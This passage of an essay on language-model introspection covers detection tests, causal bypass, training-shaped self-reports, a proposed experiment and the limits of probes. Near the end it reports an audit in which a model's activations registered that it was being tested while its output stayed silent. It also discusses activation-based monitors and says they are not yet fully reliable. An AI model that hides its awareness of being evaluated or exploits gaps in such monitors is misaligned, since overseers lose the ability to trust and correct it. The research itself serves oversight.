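Singh and colleagues conclude that accurate answers alone can't establish strong introspection, since a simple detector could give the same answers. Better evidence would be an internal feature that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that other parts of the network use, for instance to make an answer more cautious. Researchers should also be able to separate the feature from whatever triggers it. If it seems to respond to large activations, they could test it on unaltered large activations and on altered activations of ordinary size.

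Defenders have several replies. Lindsey and the other experimenters define introspection by what a model can do, and Singh and colleagues agree that these definitions are not claims of strong introspection. People may not introspect in the strong sense either, if they know their own minds by interpreting themselves or by looking at the world. Singh and colleagues also have no direct test for strong introspection, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. If a simple detector and a genuine monitor would give the same answers, we can't tell from the answers alone that the model has only the detector.

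The strong sense doesn't matter for many purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model represented B before it answered needs the model's report to depend on that state, as a smoke alarm depends on smoke. A bigger concern is whether something else could cause the same report.

### Altering the computation and asking what changed

Ferrara designed *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* to rule out some of these other causes. The test alters one part of a model's computation while it handles an ordinary benchmark question, then asks whether anything changed. It compares the model's answers with those from three kinds of control:

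- sham runs, in which nobody alters anything;
- runs with a random disturbance that affects the output about as much as the real alteration;
- a separate, unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text.

In one part of the test, the researcher asks the question after the model has finished its task. She can first remove the task and the model's answer from its view, so that it can't infer the alteration from strange words in its answer. She can also stop the alteration before the model reads the question, since the alteration might otherwise distort how the model understands it.

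If H is the share of altered runs on which a model says yes and F is the share of sham runs on which it says yes, its score is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A model that always says yes has the same H and F, so it scores zero. The detector with 20% hits and 1% false alarms would score about 1.48.

Ferrara tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, two of them (Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) far more often than the rest. Those two had a combined score of 0.0039 over 11,216 pairs of altered and sham runs. In the smaller test of all eight models, the combined score was zero. The test could detect correct reports, since a copy of Qwen that Ferrara had trained to report one type of alteration scored 5.15, with no mistakes in 200 runs.

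The information was also available inside the models. A probe at the altered layer distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, against 50% for guessing. Probing at later layers produced no errors on the 48 held-out test examples. Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but its confidence in that answer tended to be lower when its computation had been altered. Picking the less confident run from a pair would have identified the altered one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

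This suggests that the yes-or-no question was part of the problem. Macar and colleagues found that later training teaches models to deny having injected thoughts, and Fornasiere and colleagues found that models of similar size could locate a disturbance when asked which sentence it was in. So Ferrara's result is good evidence that a "no" from these models means little, but not that they can't report anything useful. Ferrara's controls were also incomplete. Only Qwen had a random disturbance that properly matched the real one, and Ferrara used only the weakest of three planned text-only observers.

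### Right about ordinary states, wrong about altered ones

Altering an internal state can also reveal that a report was accurate for the wrong reason. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report small internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was when the model read a particular word. The reports were very accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value during the run, reports about late-layer neurons at words well before the question bore no relation to the new value.

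The models had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's usual value from other information that varied with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. Similarly, a man who tells the time by how hungry he is won't notice when someone changes the clock.

They largely fixed the problem by training the models on replaced values as well:

training error = w × (error on ordinary values) + (1 − w) × (error on replaced values) + a penalty for other changes to the model

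The weight w balances the two kinds of accuracy. The models then did much better on replaced values and slightly better on ordinary ones. The advantage was greater on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. But they couldn't report on neurons or layers that weren't in their training, so this looks more like a set of separate skills than a general ability to introspect.

Tang and colleagues recommend testing both ordinary and altered states. A model that succeeds only on ordinary states may be using causal bypass, and one that succeeds only on altered states may be detecting that something is unusual.

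### Where the words came from

According to Šekrst, a self-report is evidence for its claim only if it is about the machine that produces it and is connected to the state it describes. Statements about consciousness by the small open models in Šekrst's study don't meet this standard, because training supplied the words without checking any internal state.

OLMo 2's developers first trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, then on example dialogues totaling about 0.6 billion. The dialogues made the model speak as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed its remaining claims to be conscious. The developers could do both without knowing whether the model was conscious. Its later denials are therefore weak evidence, because they repeat what the developers taught it to write.

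The argument applies equally to claims and denials of consciousness. A model trained to deny being conscious would do so whether or not it was conscious, so the likelihood ratio for its denial is 1. People who dismiss a chatbot's claim to be conscious because of its training should therefore give no weight to its denial either.

But a report learned in training can still depend on a state. Children learn the word "pain" from parents who can't feel the children's pain, and still come to use it when something hurts. The training by Tang and colleagues produced reports that followed a neuron's actual value. Šekrst says that a model whose self-reports stayed steady across different framings would count against her view, provided the steadiness didn't come from training. That condition seems too strict, since training might produce the steadiness by connecting the reports to the state. To find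 out whether it had, researchers would need to change the state.

### A test for "I am considering option B"

One test could combine the controls from these experiments. A model reads descriptions of four flats, labelled A to D, and has to recommend one without writing out any reasoning. For this test, the model is considering B if a pattern in its activations pushes its upcoming choice towards B. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since people can consider several flats at once. But the model can't make itself consider B in this sense just by writing "B", whereas it could bring B to mind that way.

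To measure the state, the researchers start with problems in which one flat is clearly best. They record the activations at the full stop that ends the descriptions, before the model has written anything, and train a probe on them to predict the model's choice. Next, they take problems in which the flats are equally good and replace the activations at the full stop with those recorded when B was best. If the model now usually chooses B, the recorded pattern influences its choice. The researchers discard any layer where the swap has no effect. Because the patterns come from ordinary runs, they are of ordinary size, unlike the very large injections that Rubin and colleagues used.

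The test uses three kinds of runs. In altered runs, the text is the same every time, and the researchers swap in activations that favour one of the four flats. In sham runs, they swap in activations from a problem with no favourite. In ordinary runs, they swap nothing, and the descriptions favour one flat. Every swap ends before the model reads the question.

In ordinary runs, the model could reread the descriptions and work out which flat was best. The software therefore stops the model from using the descriptions when it processes the question and answer, leaving it only the activations at the full stop. The model also has no output of its own to read, because it hasn't written anything about the flats.

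The model now sees a list that gives each flat a colour, in a new arrangement each time. Suppose A is green, B red, C blue and D yellow. The researchers ask, "What colour is the flat listed after the one you were considering?" (A comes after D.) The model can also answer "none". If it was considering B, the correct answer is "blue". A pattern that only made "B" more likely wouldn't produce this answer, and one that drew the model's attention to B's place in the list would produce "red". The researchers score only the first word of the answer. They also ask for the colour of the flat after D, to check that the model can still read the list and follow the instruction.

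**Comparison with other readers.** An unaltered copy of the model, a stronger model, and a classifier trained on earlier examples read the full text and try to answer for the original model. In altered runs they can only guess, because the text is the same whichever flat the swap favours. In ordinary runs they may do well, so the original model has to beat the best of them to show privileged access to its own reasoning.

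The researchers also train another copy of the model to answer the colour question, using different problems, to check that the question is answerable. They decide in advance what would count as failure. Suppose the probe identifies the swapped-in flat 95% of the time, the model's choice follows it 80% of the time, and the trained copy answers 90% of the colour questions correctly. If the original model gets only 21% right in 2,000 altered runs, where random guessing among the five answers would get 20%, that counts against introspection, because the state was present and influencing the choice but the model couldn't report it.

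Other results would point to particular explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correct in ordinary runs, guessing in altered runs | The report relies on something that usually accompanies the state |
| Guessing in ordinary runs, correct in altered runs | The model notices the disturbance but can't read its ordinary state |
| Usually gives the considered flat's own colour | The state is steering the answer directly |
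| No better than other readers in ordinary runs | No sign of privileged access there |
| Correct in both kinds of run, and better than the other readers | The report depends on the state, and the model has an advantage |

The researchers ask the model to complete "I am considering option" only after this. If it writes "B" in 60% of runs with B swapped in and in 10% of runs with another flat swapped in, the likelihood ratio is 6, which measures how strongly the original sentence counts as evidence about the model's state before it wrote that sentence.

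Success still wouldn't establish introspection in Singh and colleagues' strong sense. To test for that, the researchers could look for the components that carry information from the full stop to the colour answer and switch them off. If the model kept choosing the same flats but could no longer answer the colour question, that would at least show that reporting uses different machinery from choosing.

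### How far to trust the external checks

This test relies on a probe, which can also be wrong. If the model's reports were perfect and the probe was right 90% of the time, the model would seem to be wrong in 10% of runs. It is worse if both respond to the same irrelevant cue. If a description mentions flat B six times, the probe and the model might both pick B even though the model is leaning towards C, and their agreement would look like introspection.

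Small samples can make a useless probe look informative. Ferrara shuffled the labels 200 times, so the probe had nothing to learn, and retrained it each time. With only 48 test examples, about one shuffle in twenty still gave an accuracy of roughly 62.5% or more.

Rubin and colleagues had trouble with their probes too. Changes to the wording or numbering of the sentences affected how well a trained probe worked. In one experiment with a trained model, a probe scored higher than it should have in runs without injection, and they couldn't explain why. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, although the swap in the flat test shows that the pattern affects the choice.

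Some newer tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation pattern and a second copy to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Training rewarded closer reconstructions. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

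The reward depends on reconstruction, though, so a description can earn it without being true. Two copies of a model might settle on wording that allows good reconstruction but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with other methods. These checks are necessary because the translator is itself a language model writing fluent text about a model's state. But writing "considering option B" doesn't put B into the activations the translator has already read, so other evidence can reveal when the description is false.

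Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its layers. It averages measurements over many positions in text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions were noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version discards most of the bad measurements and filters out words that don't belong. It found the intermediate steps in models' reasoning more reliably, so the earlier version missed some of them.

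Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools like these. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without written reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.
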